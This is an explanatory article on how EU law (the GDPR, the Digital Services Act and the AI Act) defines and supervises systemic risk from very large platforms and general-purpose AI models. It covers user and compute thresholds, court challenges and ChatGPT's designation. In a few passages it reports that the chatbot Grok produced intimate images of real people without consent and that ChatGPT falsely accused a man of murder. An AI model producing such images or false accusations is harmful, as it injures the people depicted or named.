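# How EU law oversees systemic risk from large platforms and AI models, and how that relates to the GDPR

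## What do the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act each regulate?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) are European Union laws on digital technology. The GDPR covers the handling of information about people. The DSA covers companies that carry, store or spread what others put online, from internet access providers to social networks. The AI Act covers artificial intelligence that companies sell or use in the EU.

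One product can fall under all three laws because each applies for a different reason. OpenAI's ChatGPT handles its users' personal data, so the GDPR applies. It runs on the kind of AI model that the AI Act regulates. It has also counted as a very large search engine under the DSA since 31 August 2026, when the European Commission published *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

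All three laws make a company's duties depend partly on the risks it creates. Only the DSA and the AI Act contain duties about "systemic risk", roughly the risk of harm to society at large. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) treats those duties as a regulatory approach distinct from older EU risk regulation, with the European Commission as direct supervisor.

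### How an EU regulation works

The GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act are all regulations, a type of EU law that applies in the same words in every member state from its start date, without a vote in national parliaments. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the text. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit, amend and adopt it. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) ends with the standard formula that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A directive, the other main type of EU law, sets a result that each country must achieve through its own legislation.

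The DSA and the AI Act apply directly, but both rely for enforcement on national authorities that each country has to appoint and equip, and some countries have been slow to do so. In April 2024 the Commission opened infringement procedures against six countries over delays with the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Coordinators* page.

An EU regulation begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the lawmakers give their reasons. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) has 156. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. Occasionally they also explain something the articles don't, such as the difference between an AI system and an AI model.

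Lawmakers leave some matters for the Commission to settle later. It can adopt delegated acts, which are binding laws that supplement a regulation or amend its less essential parts. Under the DSA, the Commission can use them to set rules for how auditors must examine the largest platforms. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, under the AI Act it can use them to change the threshold above which a model is presumed to belong in the stricter tier. Implementing acts are narrower and cover matters such as report templates and the amount of a supervisory fee.

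Guidelines are weaker because they explain how the Commission reads a provision but are not binding. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, makes this point about the February 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system. Companies still follow guidelines closely because the Commission will enforce many of the provisions they explain. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's overview, lists four sets of guidelines completed under the AI Act by July 2026, covering prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system, general-purpose models and transparency.

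### The GDPR: personal data

The GDPR applies when an organisation processes personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, a location history, or an advertising profile linked only to a device number. Processing means almost anything an organisation can do with that data, from collecting it to deleting it. The law applies to organisations of any size, so it covers a dentist's appointment list as well as the software that picks posts for a social network's users. It also covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour there. It does not cover anonymous statistics or what private individuals do within their own households.

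Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, must tell people what it does with their data, and may collect only what its purpose requires. A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions, such as a cloud host, is a "processor" and has fewer duties.

Under Article 1, the GDPR protects natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies. It gives them rights they can exercise themselves: to see their data, have the controller correct or erase it, complain to an authority, and claim damages in court.

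Every member state has at least one independent data protection authority that enforces the GDPR. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead, under a rule known as the one-stop-shop. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission often leads. The national authorities sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidelines and makes binding decisions when authorities cannot agree on a cross-border case. The European Commission may attend EDPB meetings but cannot vote, and it cannot investigate or fine companies under the GDPR.

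### The DSA: online intermediaries

The DSA regulates companies that act as intermediaries between people who supply information and people who receive it. Article 3 lists the services it covers. "Mere conduit" services, such as internet access, transmit data. Caching services keep temporary copies to speed up transmission. Hosting services store what their users supply. An online platform, such as a social network or a marketplace, is a hosting service that also spreads users' material to the public at their request. Article 3 defines search engines separately.

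The distinction between platforms and other services can be subtle. Comments under an online newspaper's articles may fall outside the platform category because they are a side feature of the paper's own journalism, but comments on a social network fall within it.

The provider can be based anywhere, but its service needs a substantial connection to the EU. Having many users relative to an EU country's population is enough, and so is targeting people there, for instance through a local currency or local advertising. A website does not qualify just because people in the EU can open it.

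The DSA keeps the older rule that a host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. It also keeps the ban on authorities imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. It adds duties of care that increase with the provider's role. All intermediaries must explain their content rules. Hosts must also give people a way to report illegal content, and platforms must in addition handle complaints from users whose posts they removed. The strictest duties, including a yearly systemic-risk assessment, apply only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large.

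The DSA protects "recipients of the service", who may be businesses as well as individuals. Its first recital also refers to new risks for society as a whole, so its protection extends beyond a platform's own users. Article 2 lists data protection law, including the GDPR, among the rules that the DSA does not affect.

Every member state names a Digital Services Coordinator, which must act independently of government and industry. The coordinator in the country of a provider's main establishment normally supervises that provider. The Commission alone enforces the extra duties on the largest services. It can also enforce their ordinary duties, in which case the national authority does not. The coordinators meet in the European Board for Digital Services, which, unlike the EDPB, cannot decide cases. According to the Commission, the Board helps apply the Act consistently and supervise the largest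 services.

### The AI Act: AI systems and AI models

The AI Act resembles product-safety law. Most of its duties begin when a company places AI on the EU market or puts it into service there, even if the AI is free or the company is based outside the EU. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the AI, or has another firm develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer, which is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, has fewer duties. For example, a bank that buys software to score loan applicants is a deployer. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including those of people who don't use the system themselves, such as the loan applicants.

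The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 3*, an AI system works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Under *Recital 97*, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when a developer adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, the language model that OpenAI trained is a model, and the ChatGPT app, which adds a chat window, is a system. According to the European Commission, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user, typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems. A company that puts its own general-purpose model into its own product must follow both sets of rules.

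The AI Act's distinction between models and systems is somewhat unclear because Article 3 does not define "AI model" as such. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) links this gap to a policy debate that long focused on systems, and notes that it causes practical problems when lawmakers want to give model providers and system providers different obligations.

For systems, the duties depend mainly on use:

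- The law bans a few practices outright, among them certain kinds of social scoring and software that detects employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.
- High-risk systems are legal under strict conditions, such as risk management, logging and human oversight. The Commission's FAQ gives border control, law enforcement and autonomous vehicles as possible examples.
- Chatbots and deepfakes carry transparency duties.
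- Everything else, 85% of AI systems by an estimate from the time of the proposal, carries no specific duties.

A general-purpose model is hard to regulate by its use, because its provider cannot know everything that customers will build on it. The AI Act therefore requires providers of all such models to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" only for these models, and Article 3 limits it to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

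The terms "high-risk" and "systemic risk" are easy to confuse. A program that ranks job applicants can be a high-risk system, even if its abilities are modest, without being a model with systemic risk. A very capable model can be classified as having systemic risk before anyone has put it to a high-risk use.

The AI Act divides supervision in the same way, with exceptions. National market surveillance authorities, the type of body that also checks toys and machinery, oversee most high-risk systems. The Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose models and exercises it through its AI Office. The office is part of the Commission, and any reference to it in the Act is legally a reference to the Commission.

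The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, also makes the AI Office responsible for supervising two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or a sister company's, although national authorities still supervise some of these. The second is systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, oversees the AI systems that those institutions use.

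### When the rules began to apply

- 25 May 2018: the GDPR starts to apply, under Article 99 of the GDPR.
- 25 April 2023: the Commission designates the first very large platforms and search engines, five months after the DSA entered into force, as European Sources Online records.
- August 2023: the DSA's duties bind most of these services, according to Knoke, Riede and colleagues, in *Digital Services Act Decoded #1*. Other intermediaries follow on 17 February 2024.
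- 2 August 2025: duties begin for providers of general-purpose AI models, a year after the AI Act entered into force. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce those duties, as it announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
- 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI systems start to apply, first for sensitive uses such as law enforcement, then for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

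The DSA applied to the largest services first because of the scale of the societal risks and because those companies had the means to comply. The AI Act's high-risk rules for sensitive uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In both laws, the systemic-risk duties that the Commission itself supervises therefore began before many of the rules that depend on national authorities.

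| | GDPR | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Processing personal data | Offering an online intermediary service in the EU | Placing an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, or using a system there |
| Who bears the duties | Controllers and, to a lesser extent, processors | Intermediaries, above all very large platforms and search engines | Providers of systems and models; deployers of systems |
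| Whom it protects | Individuals whose data an organisation processes | Users of the service and society at large | People whom AI may affect and society at large |
| Who enforces it | Data protection authorities, which cooperate in the EDPB | Digital Services Coordinators; the Commission for the largest services | National authorities for most systems; the Commission, through the AI Office, for general-purpose models |
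| Who has systemic-risk duties | No one | Very large platforms and search engines | Providers of models with systemic risk |

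## What does EU law mean by systemic risk?

The EU first defined systemic risk in its financial law, where it means a risk of disruption to the financial system that could damage the wider economy. The DSA and the AI Act use the same term for harms to society. The DSA lists four categories of harm without defining the term. The AI Act defines it, but only for the most capable general-purpose models.

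### Finance: one failure that spreads

When a bank fails, its owners and creditors lose money. The failure becomes systemic when it brings down other banks, for instance because they had lent it money or because their own customers get worried and withdraw deposits. Local bank failures set off such cascades in the 1930s. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for them.

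The Board's founding law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy and the functioning of the EU's internal market. Article 2 defines the financial system as all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures. The potential harm must extend beyond that system, so a crash that could hurt only traders would not count.

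The regulation does not specify how the disruption spreads, although many academic definitions centre on that. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects several of them. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, for example, describes an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

### The DSA: four categories and no definition

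Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess "any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from the design or functioning of their service, or from the use people make of it. A company therefore has to examine its own software as well as misuse by others, such as networks of fake accounts. Every assessment must cover four categories:

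- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

The DSA does not explain when a harm in one of these categories becomes systemic, but the usual answer is scale. PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, a trade-press explainer, treats a single illegal post as a matter for content moderation, and the risk as systemic if the platform's advertising, interface and recommender system (the software that picks what each user sees) together spread such posts widely.

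The General Court (2025), which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, was the first court to interpret the term, in November 2025. Amazon was contesting the designation of its store as a very large platform. Relying on the term's meaning in finance, it argued that online marketplaces do not depend on one another, so they form no system and cannot create systemic risk. *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (Stanescu, 2026) explains that the Court rejected this argument. The DSA concerns risks to society as a whole that may affect a significant part of the EU's population, and a marketplace can create such risks even if its collapse would not cause other companies to fail.

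Systemic risk under the DSA therefore does not require contagion, though lawyers disagree about how much of the comparison with finance still holds. According to Stanescu, the DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk “systemic”?* presents the judgment as a break with the financial model. Stanescu replies that the DSA still supervises platforms much as financial law supervises banks, by singling out the largest and acting before harm occurs. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Stanescu is comparing methods of supervision, while the Court was dealing with the kind of risk.

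The judgment did not settle whether the four categories are exhaustive. The Observatory infers that they are, but Stanescu thinks the Court did not decide. Palumbo treats the list as open, as do Hacker and colleagues. The answer matters for harms that Article 34 does not name, such as a platform's contribution to climate change.

The meaning of "system" is also somewhat unclear. Palumbo distinguishes risks that come from a technical system, such as a recommender, from risks to a social system, such as public debate. Suppose a platform's filters wrongly remove posts by members of a minority. If only the technical origin matters, the company can count the wrongful removals, each of which restricts one person's freedom of expression. If social systems matter too, it must also consider whether the group is disappearing from public debate, even if each removal was minor. Palumbo thinks both laws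 cover both kinds of risk, since a technical origin alone would hardly justify a new legal category. The General Court's emphasis on society as a whole fits that view.

### The AI Act: a definition tied to the most capable models

Article 3(65) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains four elements:

- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
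- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact results from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The risk can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning through the companies that build products on a model and on to those who use the products.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, so the standard rises as models improve.

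The words "specific to" are the hardest part of the definition to interpret. On a strict reading, they cover only types of harm that the most advanced models alone can cause. This would exclude many of the harms that worry people most. Hacker and colleagues point out, for example, that older models can also help with cyberattacks. On a loose reading, the most advanced models need only have the capability that leads to the harm, even if weaker models share it. This would cover almost anything a chatbot does, including writing false text. On a middle reading, a harm counts if the most advanced models make it significantly more likely or more severe.

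Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open, but they conclude that the middle reading is correct. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so risk is a matter of degree. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, and Recital 111 attributes them to "particularly high capabilities". One odd consequence is that a harm does not count as systemic, however serious it is, if old and new models cause it to the same extent.

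The market element is also unclear. Read narrowly, it covers only economic effects, which would exclude much damage to elections or to people's dignity. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading in which the EU market includes the legal order that shapes it, and therefore fundamental rights. Palumbo reaches a similar result from the legal basis of the DSA and the AI Act. Both rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU legislate to improve the internal market. Lawyers should therefore read both with the market in mind, and the difference in their wording may mean little.

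The last element describes how a fault in a model spreads to the products that other companies build on it, whereas a harmful post on a platform spreads from user to user.

Contagion in the financial sense appears only in the recitals. Recital 110 ends its examples with a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". It also mentions major accidents, disinformation and harmful bias, so it does little to narrow the meaning of systemic risk.

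Outside EU law, AI researchers sometimes use the term differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies "systemic risks" to effects on jobs and human autonomy, and puts cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI under other headings. The EU's Code of Practice for model providers lists all three among its systemic risks.

### A framework for comparing the two laws

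Hacker and colleagues judge both laws against their own concept of systemic risk, which they derive from definitions in finance, complexity science and nuclear safety. It has four dimensions. A systemic risk affects a large part of a system. It causes collective harm that can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals. The damage may be irreversible. Finally, the parts of the system interact in complex ways, so effects cascade and nobody can fully predict them.

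In one of their examples, ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. The harm to him was serious, but they would not call it systemic if such cases remain rare. False output becomes systemic when there is so much of it that people lose trust in their sources of information, including evidence in court.

The framework also separates four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

- **A single model.** Many companies rely on the same model, so one bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
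- **Several models.** Developers train different models on similar data, and the models then fail in the same way. In financial markets this could make many firms sell at the same moment.
- **A model within a platform.** Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced intimate images of people without their consent, and the platform spread them.
- **A model within an institution.** Police software trained on biased records sends more patrols to the same neighbourhoods, which entrenches the bias.

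Hacker and colleagues then apply the DSA, the AI Act and their own framework to three disputed cases. They reach these conclusions:

| Is it a systemic risk? | Under the DSA | Under the AI Act | Under their framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at scale | Yes, Article 34 refers to it | Yes, though the evidence is mixed | Yes |
| Hallucinations (false statements by AI) | Yes, if the AI is part of a very large platform or search engine | Doubtful | Yes, when widespread |
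| Environmental effects | Yes, by interpretation | Yes | Yes |

The gap between the two laws is clearest for hallucinations. Under the DSA, false claims about candidates or voting procedures come under civic discourse and elections, and false claims about a person come under fundamental rights. The AI Act is harder to apply because its systemic risks must be specific to the most advanced models, and better models tend to hallucinate less. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4, both now old models. The best counter-argument is that a stronger model's remaining errors are more convincing, so people are more likely to act on them. Hacker and colleagues consider this a narrow basis for applying the Act at best. The DSA's coverage has grown since they wrote, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT as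 a very large search engine.

Their conclusion that discrimination qualifies under the AI Act is less secure than the table suggests. In the research they review, training with human or AI feedback reduces some explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to grow with size in OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama models. They add that people use the most advanced models for more purposes, so any bias harms more people. But a weaker model with as many users could do the same damage, so that added harm comes from wide use rather than capability.

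Environmental harm raises a similar problem. The most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, especially "reasoning" models, which compute for longer before they answer. But that consumption comes from a model's size and running time, and only indirectly from its capabilities. It is also unclear how emissions would spread "across the value chain" the way a biased output does.

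### Does the DSA identify systemic risk better?

Hacker and colleagues think it does, although the AI Act is the newer law. They object mainly to the way the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Much less advanced image generators already produce fake nude pictures of real people. The tie also creates what they call a moving target, because an older model may lose its systemic-risk status when developers release stronger ones, even though its own risks and uses have not changed.

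They recommend that lawmakers define systemic risk broadly and then state separately which models carry duties, for example by capability or by the size of the provider. The DSA already nearly does this. Article 33 sets the user threshold, and Article 34 describes the risks without implying that smaller platforms are harmless. The DSA also doesn't require a risk to affect the market, so a company need not describe damage to democracy in economic terms.

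This is a convincing criticism of the AI Act's wording, but the shifting standard may matter less in practice. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a fixed amount of computation, and the arrival of a stronger model does not change whether an older one exceeds that amount.

Palumbo doubts more generally that the two concepts differ much. The phrase "society as a whole" makes the AI Act's list almost as open as the DSA's, and under Recital 118 the risks can overlap when a platform contains an AI model. This argument is persuasive about the interests the two laws protect, but it does not account for the words "specific to". If hallucinations fail that test, they are not a systemic risk under the AI Act, however broadly a court reads "society".

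The choice of test cases also favours the DSA. All three are harms that ordinary models can cause, and the framework treats all three as systemic. Because the DSA does not define systemic risk, it does well when laws are judged by how many harms they can cover. The result would be different for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The AI Act's definition fits that danger closely, whereas the DSA would apply only if the model were part of a very large platform or search engine. The DSA's broad coverage also makes it difficult to know which harms fall outside the law.

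### Are the terms too vague?

Griffin (2025), in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, observes that the topics in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) could cover a huge range of policy issues. Turning them into concrete measures involves choices about values, and regulators, platforms and campaigners will compete to influence those choices. The DSA does not define "civic discourse", for instance. People may disagree about whether a platform damages it by leaving false claims about a politician online or by removing them, and data on how far the claims spread would not settle the disagreement.

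Palumbo traces the problem to civic discourse and public security, which are politically contested, whereas fundamental rights, though also broad, are established legal concepts. Palumbo knows of no earlier EU law that required companies to manage risks to such contested values. A platform may decide to restrict legal posts based on its own risk assessment. Platforms already report doing this to counter disinformation, although no EU court has confirmed that the DSA can require it. I-CONnect's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* warns that such decisions may become arbitrary without objective criteria.

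Systemic risk from platforms is also difficult to measure. For financial risk, the European Systemic Risk Board has a legal duty to help develop a common set of indicators, called a "risk dashboard". There is no agreed theory of how a recommender system destabilises a society, let alone a set of indicators for it. Hacker and colleagues report an argument by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each model the same risk in legitimate but incompatible ways. If so, regulators and platforms have no principled way to choose between the models.

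The case for open categories is that a precise list would soon be out of date. Before the DSA, the EU had separate measures against terrorist content, hate speech, copyright infringement and other specific problems. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2020), which accompanied the DSA proposal, found that these measures did not address systemic risks.

Article 34 of the DSA describes systemic risks broadly enough to cover harms from newer technology, such as Grok. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the article does not mention chatbots or image generators. Yet when Grok began to produce intimate images without consent, the article's categories of illegal content, gender-based violence and protection of minors already covered the harm.

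People who work with the categories also find them usable. *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act* (Marsh, 2024), a study for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, found that researchers' difficulties were often practical rather than conceptual, and that they could contribute evidence despite the vague definitions. Liberties and EPD, two European civil-society organisations, reviewed the platforms' early assessments and thought the lack of set guidelines may have revealed problems that a rigid format would have missed. They now want the Commission to impose a more consistent structure so outsiders can compare the assessments.

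Regulators have also begun to name specific risks within the categories. The first EU-wide report on these risks includes child sexual abuse material, dangerous toys and cosmetics, and the addictive use of social media, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by Poland's telecoms regulator, UKE.

These examples support open categories where people broadly agree on what counts as harm. Hardly anyone defends child abuse images or toxic toys, so an open category mostly lets the law cover a known harm when it appears on a new service. Open categories help much less with civic discourse, where people disagree about what counts as harm. More detailed guidance would not remove that disagreement, because whoever wrote it would have to take a side. At present the company makes that choice first, and the Commission reviews it.

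## Which platforms and AI models fall under the systemic-risk rules?

A company has systemic-risk duties only if its service or model is large enough. The DSA measures size by the number of users, and the AI Act mainly by the amount of computation used to train the model. Both are proxies for how much damage the service or model could do to society, which is much harder to measure.

### Why 45 million users?

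The DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users is about 10% of the EU's population. The European Commission reasoned that the most severe harms can arise where audiences are biggest. Its *Impact Assessment* (2020) describes the number of users as "a direct and objective proxy" for a platform's reach and potential impact. The Commission also considered replacing or supplementing user numbers with other criteria, but rejected both options.

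As a check, it compared the platforms above the threshold with those that academics and other respondents considered most risky, and found that they matched. The platforms' owners also tended to have high turnover or market value, so they could afford extra duties. The comparison supports the threshold in the obvious cases but is weaker evidence about small platforms, since experts are likely to name the services they know.

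The threshold applies to a platform's total users across the EU. A platform used by everyone in Portugal and nobody elsewhere would fall far below it, with fewer than 12 million users. A small forum where extremists plan violence would also fall below it. Yet the threshold covers some services that few people would consider a danger to society, such as the fashion retailer Zalando.

### How the Commission counts users and designates a service

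The DSA counts "active recipients". On a platform, an active recipient is anyone who posts something or sees what others have posted, with or without an account. On a search engine, it is anyone who enters a query and sees results. Under Recital 77, companies should, where possible, count a person who uses both the website and the app only once, and they may leave out bots.

Companies count their own users and must publish a six-month average at least twice a year. The Commission issued guidance on the count in 2023, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. There is still no common method, which was one of Zalando's complaints in court, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*.

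When a service reaches 45 million users, the European Commission designates it as very large. The Commission can rely on the company's own user count or on other information. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. A company can dispute the count, but it cannot avoid designation by showing that its service is harmless. The Commission withdraws the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year. At the end of August 2026 there were 28 designated services, according to the Commission.

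### The court challenges by Zalando and Amazon

Zalando sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods on the same site through its "Partner Programme". The General Court held that only the Partner Programme makes Zalando an online platform, because Zalando itself supplies the information about its own stock. The dispute was therefore about how many visitors had seen the partners' offers. The Commission counted all of the site's visitors, more than 83 million a month. Zalando claimed about 30 million, based on the value of the partners' sales.

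The General Court sided with the Commission on 3 September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, 2025). A visitor counts after seeing a partner's offer, even without buying anything, so sales were the wrong measure. Some products had a single page for all sellers, and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen partners' information, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen it. A company that mixes its own content with other people's therefore has to measure the two audiences separately or accept the larger number.

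Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). The appeal has six grounds, including that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). It was still pending in March 2026 (Austrian Parliament, *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union*, 2026). If Zalando wins on the burden of proof, the Commission may have to show how many people actually saw third-party content on other mixed services.

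Amazon's case was different because Amazon had itself reported more than 45 million users, as the case note *GC* explains (Pingen, 2025). Amazon challenged the law instead. It argued that marketplaces create no systemic risk and that the extra duties violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property.

The General Court dismissed the action on 19 November 2025. It accepted that the duties can be expensive and interfere with Amazon's freedom to run its business, but found the interference justified. It also held that a distinction based on user numbers is "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *DSA* (2025). This standard is lenient because the lawmakers had broad discretion. The judges only had to decide whether the threshold was defensible, and did not consider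 whether another measure would be better.

### The designation of ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes user figures only for ChatGPT's web search feature. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Search Engine Journal and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Reporting period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
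|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The feature was far above the threshold by October 2025, when OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure, but the Commission took another ten months to designate it because it was unclear whether ChatGPT met the legal definition of a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT writes an answer instead of listing links. The Verfassungsblog article argued that the definition should depend on what a service does for its users, and that chatbots therefore qualify.

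Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say they made a similar argument in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. They add that since 2024 OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as a search engine in its own DSA reports, for the duties that apply to search engines of any size. That would have made it awkward for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT was not a search engine once the classification could bring stricter duties.

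On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, based on the 159.1 million users that OpenAI had reported for the six months to March. In its brief published reasoning, the Commission said that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine. On the same day it designated Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as platforms, because their users publish material for other users. All three have until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, because OpenAI's EU establishment is in Ireland.

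It is unclear whether the designation also covers conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. This matters because some of the most serious worries about chatbots, such as emotional dependency, have little to do with search. The Next Web reports that the designation does not cover these conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine leave the question open, though they think the chat function could be one of the "related systems" that Article 34 requires a company to assess along with its service. The Commission has said it can now investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and "where applicable, any related system", which is compatible with either view.

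The rules have been applied to only part of an app before. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. The Zalando judgment also separated the partners' offers from the shop's own. ChatGPT is harder to divide, because the same model writes answers with and without a web search, often within one conversation. Assessing the search answers without examining that model would be difficult. The case for covering a conversation about loneliness that involves no search is much weaker.

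Agence Europe reports the Commission's position that the DSA can also cover large AI models without their own designation when a company builds them into an already designated service. The DSA applies to Grok on this basis.

### The compute threshold for AI models

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs in the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

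Computation is a convenient proxy because developers can estimate it before they train a model, and models that used more of it have generally been more capable. User numbers are only available after release, which would be too late if the danger is that a model helps someone build a weapon.

For language models, there is a common rule of thumb:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

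Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Take two models that each learn from 15 trillion tokens:

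- With 100 billion parameters, training takes 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold.
- With 400 billion parameters, it takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is more than three times the threshold.

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model in the example would also cross it if its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives only a first estimate, because under Recital 111 the total also includes compute used for later training and for generating synthetic training data. A model can therefore pass the threshold after its main training run.

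### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it. A provider can learn this before training has finished. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses when a developer can be reasonably certain that a model will exceed the threshold.

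Unlike a platform under the DSA, the provider can argue that its model should be exempt despite its size. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it can show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but presents no systemic risk. It can send these arguments with the notification, but the Commission can reject them, and Article 52 describes such exemptions as exceptional.

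The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation;
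- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, and how autonomously the model can work;
- the number of users, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The AI Act therefore also considers reach, but only as one factor when the Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. A model's abilities as an agent could also lead to designation. The Commission says autonomy and access to tools "can be decisive", but calls its views on agents preliminary. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

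### When does a company that modifies a model become its provider?

Many companies take an existing model and train it further, for example on legal or medical texts. If each counted as the provider of a new model, thousands of small firms could have duties meant for the largest developers.

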